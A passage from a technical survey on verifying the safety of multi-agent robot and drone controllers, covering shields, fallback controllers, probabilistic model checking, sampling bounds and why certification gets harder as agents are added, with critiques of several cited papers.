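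One way to compute a shield is to solve a safety game between the controller and its environment. Engineers first divide positions and speeds into a finite number of states. The algorithm starts with all collision-free states. It removes a state if, for every action available there, the environment has a response that leads to a collision or a removed state. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The shield then allows only actions certain to keep the robot in the remaining states.

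Suppose the western robot has broken down in the crossing. The southern robot moves 0 to 3 cells per step and can change that speed by 1 each step. The pair $(d, v)$ gives its distance to the blocked cell and its current speed.

- In the first round, the algorithm removes (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), because even the hardest braking leads straight into the blocked cell.
- In the second round it removes (3, 3). The robot can slow to 2, but this takes it to (1, 2).
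- In the third round nothing changes, because from (4, 3) the robot can brake to (2, 2), then to (1, 1), and then stop.

The resulting shield forces a robot at full speed to start braking six cells away. If it held its speed for one more step, it would reach (3, 3).

If the environment can add a cell of sliding to any move, the algorithm removes every state with speed 3 and a distance of five cells or less. A probabilistic model checker would account for how often the wheels slide, but the game assumes they slide whenever sliding does harm.

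A centralised shield plays this game for the whole team and quickly becomes too large as robots are added. With 100 cells and four speeds, one robot has 400 states, two robots have 160,000 joint states, and four have about 26 billion. Coarser cells reduce the number of states, but they make the shield more cautious, because a robot anywhere in a cell blocks the whole cell.

Factored shields divide the state space into pieces, such as areas of the floor, and compute a separate shield for each. Garg and colleagues report that this let one method scale from two agents to four in a grid world. A later version changes the division as the agents move. The shields must coordinate at the boundaries, because a robot that leaves one area safely may enter an occupied cell in the next.

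Decentralised shields give each agent its own list of permitted actions, so the agents need no central monitor. Every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. At the crossing, it is safe for both robots to wait or for only one to go. If both lists included "go", both robots could go at once. One robot's list therefore has to leave out "go" at that moment, even though going would often have been safe. The designers could alternate which robot may go, so that neither waits forever.

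Marzari and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had demonstrated this kind of shielding mainly in small, discrete settings. The guards on the Interstate 24 speed signs operate at a larger scale, but they enforce fixed rules, which is easier.

### Fallback controllers

The Simplex arrangement combines a complex, unverified controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified one. A switch leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still take over safely. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

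Model predictive shielding applies this idea to learned policies. At each step, it predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action once and then followed a backup policy. If the backup policy would bring the robot into a set of states where it can remain safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over immediately.

Suppose the southern robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, decides every 0.2 seconds, and has 1.5 metres of free floor ahead. Its backup policy brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so stopping takes 1.125 metres. If the robot keeps its speed for one more step, it covers 0.3 metres and can still stop within a total of 1.425 metres, so the shield allows the step. At the next decision it has 1.2 metres left. Another step at full speed would leave 0.9 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the backup policy takes over and the robot stops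 with 7.5 centimetres to spare.

This works at every step because the previous check showed that the backup policy would succeed from the current state. It requires the run to start in such a state and the prediction to be correct. If the wet floor lengthens the braking distance by 10%, the robot in this example overshoots by about 4 centimetres.

In a team, one robot's emergency stop can endanger the robot behind it. According to Garg and colleagues, a multi-agent version of predictive shielding decides for each agent whether it needs the backup policy, so one robot doesn't stop the whole warehouse. This requires a central computer, which may limit the size of the team.

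Predictive safety filters are less abrupt. They search for the action closest to the proposed one that still lets the robots reach a set of states where they can stay safe. Garg and colleagues describe a distributed version in which neighbours negotiate how much of the safety margin each may use. This version requires linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. Another version drops the requirement that the plan end in a safe set, which makes the search faster but removes the guarantee that a safe action will always exist. No such failure was reported in its hardware experiments.

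A fallback controller also needs a safe state to aim for. A warehouse robot can stop and a quadrotor can hover, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

### When another robot breaks the rules

All these guarantees depend on how the agents move, what they can sense and what the other agents do.

| Approach | Motion | Sensing | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAR | Known linear equations | States of all agents, with bounded errors | Follow known, fixed networks |
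| Graph barrier functions | Known equations, the same for every agent | Accurate states of nearby agents | Satisfy the same barrier condition |
| Shield from a safety game | A finite model that includes every possible move | The correct state in that model | Obey their own shields, or make only moves that the model includes |
| Fallback controller | A model accurate enough to predict the fallback | Enough to tell whether the fallback still works | Move as predicted, or within known limits |

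If an attacker takes over the western robot and drives it toward the southern one, ReBAR's proof no longer applies, because the attacker has replaced one of the two networks the proof covers. The southern robot may also be unable to satisfy the learned barrier condition, which depends on how the western robot moves. A safety game can include hostile moves, but it may then exclude every state in which the two robots share an open floor. If the western robot can move at 2 metres per second and the southern robot at 1.5, no controller can keep them apart indefinitely.

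Engineers can still prove the weaker property that the southern robot is never moving when contact occurs. Braking from 1.5 metres per second takes the southern robot 1.5 seconds and 1.125 metres, during which the attacking western robot covers up to 3 metres. The robots may also close 0.7 metres before the next decision. The southern robot must therefore start braking when the western robot is about 4.8 metres away, compared with about 1.4 metres for a stationary obstacle. In a busy warehouse, robots that treated every teammate this way would spend much of their time standing still.

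## What can model checking and sampling establish when proof is out of reach?

If two robots collide once in a million crossings, no one can prove that they never collide, but the risk may be acceptable. Engineers can instead try to establish the probability of a collision. Probabilistic model checking computes it from a model of the system, and sampling estimates it from simulated or real runs.

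### Probabilities from a model

A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model. For probabilities, the model is often a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each possible next state. Engineers write the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a limit on collisions looks like this:

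$$P_{\le 0.01}[\Diamond\, \text{collision}]$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula holds if the probability that a collision ever occurs during the run is at most 1%. A square, $\Box$, means "always".

Suppose both robots are waiting at the edge of the warehouse crossing. At each step, they get across safely with probability 0.59, collide with probability 0.01, and both keep waiting with probability 0.40, which leaves them in the same state. The probability $x$ of an eventual collision satisfies

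$$x = 0.01 + 0.4x$$

so $x \approx 0.017$. The formula is false, because the robots may face the 1% risk several times. A model checker solves one such equation for every state.

Model checking gives an answer that is correct for the model, up to rounding. But the model needs a finite list of states and known probabilities, and a neural network that takes continuous distances as input provides neither.

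### Exact checks of small systems

Some tools avoid this problem by analysing the networks directly and leaving out probabilities. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks several networks with memory against formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as $\Box\,(\text{gap} > 1)$, which must hold on every possible run. As in the safety games described earlier, the environment model specifies which states may come next but not their probabilities. A positive result therefore guarantees that the closed-loop system satisfies the formula whichever of those states occurs at each step.

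They use three procedures. The first unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps and searches for a violation, using bounds and mixed-integer programming like those described earlier. The second searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat forever. A run in which two robots wait for each other forever is a lasso, and it disproves the claim that they eventually cross. The third searches for an invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave.

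An algorithm can always answer questions about a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can answer every question about runs of unlimited length, so the second and third procedures sometimes fail. The method also requires the networks and the environment to be piecewise linear, at least approximately.

Earlier tools from Lomuscio's group handled either several agents without memory or a single agent with memory. The 2025 method handles several agents with memory. It was up to ten times faster than earlier tools on questions about a fixed number of steps, tested on benchmark tasks from the Gymnasium and PettingZoo libraries. A separate line of research verifies neuro-symbolic agents, which combine neural networks with symbolic rules. The examples that Dong and colleagues cite had two agents.

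### From neural networks to decision trees

For a larger team, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) replaces each network with a decision tree that a model checker can handle. Teams of three, five or seven simulated drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays in place or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 code words to drones within eight cells.

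A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within 3.5 cells. To build the trees for five drones, Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions by the networks. Each tree had about 1,800 questions and was up to 15 levels deep. On 20,000 other decisions, the tree chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time. Trees built only from the 14 numbers that a drone observes matched the network 78.2% of the time, so the researchers designed 50 extra features, such as the number of drones within radio range.

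They then translated the trees into PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. PRISM works with whole numbers here, so "within 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The model also departs from the tree's choice in about 6% of decisions, because the recorded decisions at the end of each branch were not unanimous. The query for a collision between drones 1 and 2 is short:

$$P_{=?}[\,F\,(x_1 = x_2 \wedge y_1 = y_2)\,]$$

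Here $F$ means "eventually". Two drones that swap neighbouring cells would not count as colliding, although a separate minimum-distance property would detect the swap.

A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check collisions pair by pair and add up the results:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

Five drones form 10 pairs, and each pair's model has about 160,000 reachable states. The model represents the other drones as random processes, with behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

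The five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The table compares some of the results with simulations of the original networks, where the paper reports them.

| Property, per episode of up to 200 steps | Required | PRISM model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
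| Minimum distance kept throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| All drones stay connected by radio | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All three targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | – |

The paper also reports a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks. It describes mission success as capturing all the targets, but the networks did this in only 48.2% of simulated episodes, and the paper does not explain the difference.

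The method worked less well with continuous messages. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the check on two other designs, CommNet and TarMAC, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers. They had to sort these messages into 128 groups for PRISM. The trees then matched the networks on only about 85% of decisions, and the checks took around three hours. This gives designers who want to use this kind of model checker a reason to choose discrete messages from the start.

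### What the drone result guarantees

The result covers normal operation, in which the drones start at random positions, their sensors are accurate, and nobody falsifies a message. There is no perturbation set, so even a perfect result would not be a robustness certificate. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that it doesn't cover clustered or adversarial starting positions.

The trees are also not the networks. An agreement of 97.9% sounds high, but five drones make up to 1,000 decisions per episode, so a tree and its network would disagree about 21 times. The paper derives a limit on how much this can matter:

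$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement. With $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the upper limit on the collision probability is 4.2, which, as the paper points out, rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network on more than 99.996% of decisions, even before counting each drone's disagreements separately.

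The way the model represents the other drones' behaviour is another weak point. It sorts their situations into 48 types and estimates what happens in each, typically from 87 observations. The sum over pairs is a valid upper bound only if the probability for each pair is correct, and these probabilities are estimates. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimates with ranges, which they expect would raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

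For seven drones, the paper does make a worst-case claim, but its own arithmetic contradicts it. It allows an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and concludes that the total stays well below the 1% threshold. The error alone exceeds that threshold, and adding it to the computed collision rate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. The 0.08 figure is how far the team's collision rate moved when the researchers halved the data used to estimate the other drones' behaviour. If it describes the whole team, multiplying it by 21 overstates the error, but a shift observed in one test still cannot bound the error in general.

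The threshold's origin is doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to an FAA advisory circular, AC 90-48, which they say specifies a probability of less than 1% for loss of separation between unmanned aircraft. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such figure. It is non-binding advice to pilots on seeing and avoiding other aircraft, and its only advice about drones is to stay vigilant. The paper cites an older edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), which is an unlikely source for a limit on drones because the agency summarises it as a warning to pilots about midair collisions. If the limit did exist, the team would fail it, because the drones came too close to each other in 2.8% of episodes in the model.

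The simulations of the original networks are better evidence. In all six comparisons the paper lists, the networks did better than the model, so the model was pessimistic where the researchers could check it. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when drones were within two cells of each other, which may explain why the collision figures are so close. But if engineers trust the model because of the simulations, they could use the simulations to bound the collision rate directly.

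### Hoeffding's inequality

A bound on sampling error needs no model of the drones or their networks. Let $\mu$ be the true average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of episodes with a collision, and let $\hat\mu$ be the average over $n$ independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, engineers need

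$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 4,612 episodes. The number is the same for two drones or two hundred, and for networks of any size. But halving the margin quadruples it, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events because it allows for the most variable distribution possible. If the networks collided in 20 of 10,000 independent episodes, which would match the reported 0.2%, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, above the threshold. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact distribution of yes-or-no outcomes and gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. The 3/n rule is approximately the same calculation for a record without failures.

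That limit applies directly to the networks and needs no trees, pairs or assumptions about neighbours. Model checking can still show which states lead to a collision, and it can compute probabilities too small to measure by sampling, if the model is accurate.

### Sampling what a policy remembers

Sampling may also help with policies that have memory, for which exact tools can report violations that could never happen. Suppose the southern robot sees a clear lane at the crossing, but the western robot disappeared behind a shelf a moment ago. The southern robot should wait, and whether it does depends on the numbers in its network's memory.

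Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how many of the possible memories lead to a wrong action. They define the quantity of interest as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}\{h \in \mathcal{H}^* : f(h, o) \le 0\}}{\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

where $h$ is a memory, $o$ is the current observation, and $f(h,o) \le 0$ means that the robot picks a forbidden action. $\mathcal{H}$ contains every combination of numbers that the memory could hold, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ contains only those that a real history can produce. Computing this volume exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known.

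Their method, RNN-ProVe, has three stages.

1. During training, it records which memories the policy has in each state of the environment.
2. It uses these records to train a classifier, a second network that judges whether a given memory could occur in a given state.
3. For a state of interest, it draws memories at random from $\mathcal{H}$, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to a forbidden action.

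Marzari and Marchesini tested it on single robots that cross a grid with obstacles and on pairs of robots that push a large box together. In the box task, a violation means a robot in front of the box doesn't push. They compute a rate for each robot and report the higher one. The results below use a million random memories and a stated confidence of 99%.

| Task | Grid | Size of memory | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Stated error (points) | RNN-ProVe's time |
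|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 1 robot | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% | 1.0 | 27 ms |
| Navigation, 1 robot | 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% | 1.05 | 21 ms |
| Navigation, 1 robot | 16 × 16 | 12 | None after 45 min | 0.79% | 2.61 | 22 ms |
| Box pushing, 2 robots | 10 × 10 | 16 | Not applicable | 1.18% | 1.76 | 18 ms |
| Box pushing, 2 robots | 20 × 20 | 32 | Not applicable | 1.73% | 2.12 | 48 ms |

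Without the classifier, random sampling gave a violation rate of 23.87% on the smallest grid, because most of the sampled memories could never occur. The run times are short, but they almost certainly exclude the time needed to train the classifier.

In both box-pushing tasks, the stated error is larger than the measured rate. Even if the guarantee is valid, the true rate on the smaller grid could be anything from zero to 2.94%, so the result is an upper limit and doesn't show that violations occur. The limit also applies to the worse of the two robots, so the chance that at least one fails to push could be up to twice as high.

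### Does the stated error hold?

RNN-ProVe's guarantee applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the classifier's error rate and once to the share of violations. The total error is

$$\epsilon = \hat e + \epsilon_{\text{clf}} + \epsilon_{\text{ver}}$$

where $\hat e$ is the classifier's error rate on held-out data, $\epsilon_{\text{clf}}$ is the margin on that rate, and $\epsilon_{\text{ver}}$ is the margin on the share of violations. In the paper's example, both margins are 0.02 and each may fail with probability 0.0005. The formula then requires

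$$\frac{\ln(4000)}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 10{,}368$$

samples for each margin. The paper prints $\ln(2000)$ and 10,362, a harmless slip. The samples for the second margin have to be memories that the classifier accepted, though, so the number of random draws is larger. On the 4 × 4 grid, where it accepted about 13% of them, 10,368 accepted memories would take some 81,000 draws.

The proof has more serious problems. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the classifier's error on memories like those in the held-out data, which resemble its training data. RNN-ProVe then applies the classifier to memories drawn uniformly from all of $\mathcal{H}$, most of which may look nothing like those data. A classifier can be right on 99.98% of the held-out examples and wrong on a tenth of the uniform draws, and the theorem has no term for this difference.

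The definition also divides by the volume of all of $\mathcal{H}$, while the measured share divides by only the memories that the classifier accepted. On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of the million memories drawn, and about 1,800 of those (1.42%) led to a violation. The definition's estimate should be 0.18%, the share of all memories drawn, but the theorem uses 1.42%. The difference of 1.24 points is larger than the stated error of 1.0.

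Dividing by the number of accepted memories also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose real memories make up 0.1% of $\mathcal{H}$, and the classifier accepts all of them along with 1% of the impossible ones. In a million draws, it would accept about 1,000 real memories and 10,000 impossible ones. The violation rate would then mostly describe memories the robot can never have, even though the classifier is right on 99% of the draws.

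The definition has another problem in tasks with discrete observations and actions. The set of possible histories is countable, and if the memory starts from a fixed value, each history produces a single point in $\mathcal{H}$. A countable set of points has zero volume, so the quantity in the definition is exactly zero for every policy. RNN-ProVe instead measures the share of violations in a region that the classifier draws around the memories seen in training.

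RNN-ProVe's estimates may still be useful. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which memories are possible, which gave a result of 1.44%, against RNN-ProVe's 1.42%. This is good evidence that the classifier worked for a memory of four numbers. The 8 × 8 comparison is weaker evidence because the exact method there relied on the same learned classifier. The box-pushing results have no independent check. Ten times as many draws should yield about ten times as many accepted memories, as they did in the navigation tasks, but in both box-pushing tasks the number only doubled, from 20,320 to 41,061 on the smaller grid. Marzari and Marchesini don't explain why.

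Engineers could get a valid bound more simply by running the policy many times, recording whether it chose a forbidden action when it first reached the state of interest, and applying the Clopper-Pearson method to the runs that got there. This measures how often the violation happens under the tested conditions. It would miss memories that are possible but very rare, which RNN-ProVe gives more weight and which an attacker might be able to bring about.

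### Performance in a new warehouse

The bounds so far concern one environment. A company that sells robots also wants to know how they will do at the next customer's site. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* treats each environment as a task drawn from an unknown distribution $D$. For a required performance $B$, it certifies that

$$\Pr_{M \sim D}\left[J_M(\pi) \ge B\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

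with confidence $1-\delta$, where $J_M(\pi)$ is the average performance of policy $\pi$ in task $M$.

This requires two layers of sampling. Suppose engineers test the robots in 200 simulated warehouses, with 1,000 runs in each, and require a success rate of at least 95%. They first compute a lower bound on the success rate in each warehouse, allowing each bound to be wrong with probability $\beta = 0.0001$. With the Clopper-Pearson method, a warehouse passes if at least 975 of its 1,000 runs succeed. With Hoeffding's inequality, even 1,000 successes would give a lower bound of only 93.2%, so no warehouse could pass.

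The second step uses the number of warehouses that passed to put a lower bound on the share of new ones that would meet the requirement, allowing for the chance that a few of the 200 lower bounds are wrong. If all 200 pass, the paper's formula certifies with 99% confidence that at least about 93% of new warehouses meet the requirement. That figure would be 97.7% if the engineers knew each success rate exactly and didn't have to estimate it.

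The experiments covered a grid with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, and a navigation task with varying instructions. The certified figures never exceeded the performance measured in ten million runs per environment, and were close to it where safety was high. All the policies control a single agent, but the method uses only the results of runs, so it should apply equally to a team if each run yields one score for the whole team.

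For runs of unlimited length, the score must not be able to fall after the engineers stop watching. The crossing's 10-point collision penalty breaks this rule unless the engineers subtract the worst possible future loss in advance. Runs with a fixed number of steps don't have this problem.

The certificate covers average performance in a new warehouse, so it allows occasional crashes there. To certify the outcome of a single future run, the engineers would have to test one run in each of many warehouses, because repeated runs in the same warehouse are not independent evidence about new warehouses.

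The certificate applies only to new warehouses from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it covers wet floors only in proportion to how often they occur in the sample. In the example, up to 7% of new warehouses may fall short, and these could be the ones with wet floors. An attacker could also create these conditions on purpose.

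## Why do certificates get harder as agents are added?

Farooq and Iqbal needed 52 minutes to check a team of five simulated drones and almost four hours to check a team of seven. Four difficulties can contribute to such growth: a single network is already hard to analyse, joint states and actions multiply with each new agent, errors build up over a run, and policies may use memory or attention. The main remedy is to check agents separately, but this is valid only for some properties.

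### The cost of analysing one network

Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network pick a forbidden action is NP-complete. An engineer can quickly check a given input by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that none exists, for every network.

Counting the bad inputs, those that lead to a forbidden output, is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's violation rate as the share of inputs in a region that are bad, and proves that computing it exactly is #P-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks so that each solution of a puzzle corresponds to exactly one bad input. A program that quickly counted bad inputs could therefore quickly count the solutions of any such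 puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

The exact method counts bad inputs by using a verifier to check whether a region contains any bad input, and then whether it contains any good one. If it contains both, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. In a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs were bad (87.7%). A third input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 101. A laser scanner with 64 beams would have more than $10^{128}$ possible inputs.

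For larger networks, the method repeatedly splits the region so that each part holds about half of the bad inputs found by sampling, and keeps one part at random. Once the part is small enough, it counts the bad inputs exactly and scales the result up. This gives a probabilistic lower bound on the violation rate, which can justify rejecting a policy. To accept a policy, engineers need an upper bound, which they could get by counting good inputs the same way. The rate also treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, although a real robot meets some far more often than others.

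These hardness results concern the worst network of a given size, so they don't show how long it will take to verify a particular robot's network. In 2023, Garg and colleagues described verification as generally intractable beyond a few hundred neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool in the seventh verification competition in 2026 resolved 94% of the problems on the main track, which included a controller benchmark with 203,000 parameters. Methods are still improving. Kaulen and colleagues report a claim by the developers of α,β-CROWN that a new technique can cut the running time of some stability proofs by more than half.

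However, competition results may make verification look easier than it is. In 2025, whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which could total at most six hours, so proposers probably chose problems they expected some tool to solve fairly quickly. A verifier can still fail on a small network if the input region is large.

### Joint states and actions

If each of $N$ agents has $|A|$ actions, the team has $|A|^N$ joint actions. Farooq and Iqbal's drones had five actions each.

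| Agents | Joint actions, $5^N$ | Individual actions, $5N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 50 | About $8.9 \times 10^{34}$ | 250 |

Some methods don't have to list the joint actions. In a given situation, each fixed network outputs one action, so proving that a team of 50 keeps the same joint action takes 50 checks. A central shield or a search over the team's possible runs may have to consider every combination of the agents' actions. Joint states also multiply as agents are added, so a central shield for even four warehouse robots can require billions of states.

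Adding agents increases the computation needed to analyse their networks, especially when one query links them all. Ten networks with 300 ReLUs each take about ten times as long to check separately as one. A single query that links all ten has 3,000 ReLUs and up to $2^{3000}$ combinations of active and inactive units, compared with $2^{300}$ for one network.

Many joint states can never occur, and good tools exploit this. A pair of drones in Farooq and Iqbal's model has about $8.8 \times 10^{15}$ joint states, but the model checker found only about 160,000 that the drones could reach. Farooq and Iqbal summarise the total run time for $N$ drones as roughly $3.8N^{2.9}$ minutes, which would be manageable growth. But that formula gives 92 minutes for three drones, while they report 18. Between five and seven drones, run time grew roughly as $N^{4.4}$. Three team sizes are too few to establish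 a trend, and Farooq and Iqbal expect to need a different decomposition beyond seven or eight drones.

### Time, memory and attention

Whether small errors matter over a long run depends on how the controllers respond to them. Suppose sensor errors push a robot up to 1 centimetre off course at each step. If its controller removes 5% of the deviation each time, the total deviation never exceeds 20 centimetres. If the deviation instead grows by 5% per step, a single error of 1 centimetre becomes 2.7 centimetres after 20 steps and more than 170 metres after 200.

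Other agents can amplify an error too. In a convoy where each car brakes 10% harder than the one in front, the tenth car brakes 2.4 times as hard as the first. The fiftieth would have to brake 107 times as hard, so in practice cars towards the back stop. If each car were checked separately and allowed to brake up to 10% harder than the one in front, every car would pass.

Chance errors also accumulate across agents and steps. Ten agents make 2,000 decisions in 200 steps. If each decision is wrong with probability 1 in 100,000, independently of the rest, about 2% of runs contain a wrong decision. To reduce that to 0.1%, the error rate per decision has to fall to about 1 in 2 million.

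Memory gives each agent extra inputs whose values no sensor limits. If each of ten agents remembers 32 numbers, a joint analysis has 320 extra inputs and must determine which combinations real histories can produce. Marzari and Marchesini prove that measuring the share of possible memories that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard. An older approach copies the network once for each time step and verifies the copies as one large network, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the run.

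Attention lets a network vary how much weight it gives each input, such as a message or a neighbouring robot. The network computes these weights with exponentials and multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Exact solvers rely on the network becoming linear once they fix which ReLUs are active, but these operations keep it nonlinear. Attention can also cover histories of varying length, which a fixed list of input ranges describes poorly. In their survey of verification for reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues treat both problems as open.

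Some verifiers can still bound such networks. Two entrants in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, accept both recurrent networks and transformers, which are built around attention. But a bound on one output doesn't cover the steps that follow. The survey lists one method for transformers, which proves robustness only for single decisions, and rates it not yet ready for reinforcement-learning policies. This gap affects robot teams because graph networks such as the one in GCBF+ use attention to handle a changing number of neighbours.

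### Two correct proofs and a collision

Checking each agent separately avoids most of the growth that comes from checking them jointly. Whether the separate results imply a guarantee for the team depends on the property being certified.

Suppose a shelf at the warehouse crossing hides the two robots from each other. Each sees an empty crossing and chooses "go". A solver proves that sensor errors of up to half a metre don't change either choice, and that each robot obeys its own safety rule, which is never to go when it sees something in the crossing. The robots still collide, even though all these proofs are correct. They would also collide under any sensor error of up to half a metre, because neither robot would wait.

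They broke the rule that they must not both go, which a check on one robot's action can't test.

Marzari and Marchesini define a team's violation rate as the rate of its worst agent, and the survey likewise says that the worst-performing agent determines whether the system is safe. This works for checking whether any agent ever breaks its own rule, because if the worst agent never does, no agent does. But the worst agent's rate can be lower than the probability that at least one agent breaks a rule.

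In the larger box-pushing task, the measured rate was about 1.7%. If ten agents each break a rule with that probability, independently of one another, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.017)^{10} \approx 0.16$$

If each agent has a 1.7% chance of failing and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 agents fails is about 58%. Real agents may not fail independently, since they often run the same network in similar conditions. For a team of ten, the chance of at least one failure would be 1.7% if all the agents always failed together, and 17% if no two ever did. An operator who doesn't know how the failures overlap can rely only on the 17% upper limit.

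### When separate checks are enough

Checking each agent separately is enough when the team's property is a list of requirements on individual agents, such as avoiding fixed shelves or staying below a speed limit.

Verifying collision avoidance requires checking pairs of agents, and the number of pairs rises from 45 in a team of ten to 1,225 in a team of 50. If all agents run the same network and only their relative positions matter, one proof may cover many pairs. But each proof must still account for how other agents can affect the pair's behavior, such as when a robot is caught between two others in a narrow aisle. Garg and colleagues leave open how pairwise verification should handle such conflicts.

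Adding up the collision probabilities of all pairs gives a valid upper bound on the total risk, but the bound becomes more pessimistic as agents are added. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal's sum was 0.12%, close to the 0.10% they got from a joint model. They calculate that ten drones with a collision probability of 0.03% per pair would give a total of 1.35%, which they describe as approaching their 1% limit although it exceeds it. At the same rate per pair, the total for 50 drones would be 37%, even if the true probability were much lower. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking groups of nearby drones jointly and then combining the groups, which would leave fewer terms to add.

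A proof about one agent can also assume that the others follow certain rules, as long as someone proves that they do. Suppose the southern robot may enter the crossing only on even-numbered time steps, the western robot may enter only on odd-numbered ones, and each clears the crossing within one step. A solver can check each network against its own rule, and if both pass, the robots cannot collide in the crossing, whatever else the networks do.

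Proving that each robot can go safely if the other waits would not be enough, because neither proof would show that either robot will wait. When assumptions depend on each other, engineers can avoid a circular argument by proving that each agent meets its guarantee at the next step if all agents have met theirs so far. These guarantees can also be probabilistic. Farooq and Iqbal give the example of a drone that sends a warning with probability at least 0.9 when another drone is within three cells.

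A limited interaction range can make a proof independent of team size. If at most four robots can be near a crossing at once, a proof for four may cover a warehouse with 50. The proof has to hold for every way robots can enter and leave the area, because a breakdown elsewhere can cause a queue that later reaches the crossing. Garg and colleagues report that pairwise reachability results combine into a guarantee for the whole team only under assumptions about how sparsely the agents are spread.

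Some properties, such as whether a team of drones stays connected by radio, depend on the whole network. If the radio links are fixed in advance, keeping each linked pair within range is enough. If drones may drop some links and form others, they need a calculation that takes the whole network into account.

Splitting the safety problem into pairs of agents can also reduce performance. Garg and colleagues cite a comparison in which a central safe controller completed more tasks than one that considered only pairs. A pairwise rule may stop a robot to avoid a conflict that a planner considering all the robots could resolve by moving a third one.

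### Guarantees over a set of environments

Distributionally robust Markov games address changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a wet floor, which most certificates for observations and messages don't cover. A Markov game models several players acting in a shared environment, where each player may have its own reward. The robust version evaluates a policy by its worst expected reward over a set of environment models around the simulator's.

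The set often limits total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that an adversary may move between outcomes. If $p$ is the simulated distribution over next states and $u(s')$ is the value of continuing from state $s'$, the worst case within distance $\rho$ is

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho} \;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,u(s')$$

Suppose a move at the crossing succeeds with probability 0.99, for a score of 2, and ends in a crash with probability 0.01, for a score of −10. The average score is 1.88. With $\rho = 0.05$, the adversary can raise the crash probability to 0.06, and the average falls to 1.28. Like other bounds on average performance, this one doesn't rule out crashes. It also doesn't cover false sensor readings unless the model includes them.

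Most theoretical work looks for an equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to depart from the plan. A common target is the coarse correlated equilibrium, where a mediator recommends actions to all players and no player can do better by committing in advance to ignore the recommendations. The robust version applies the same condition to each player's worst-case rewards.

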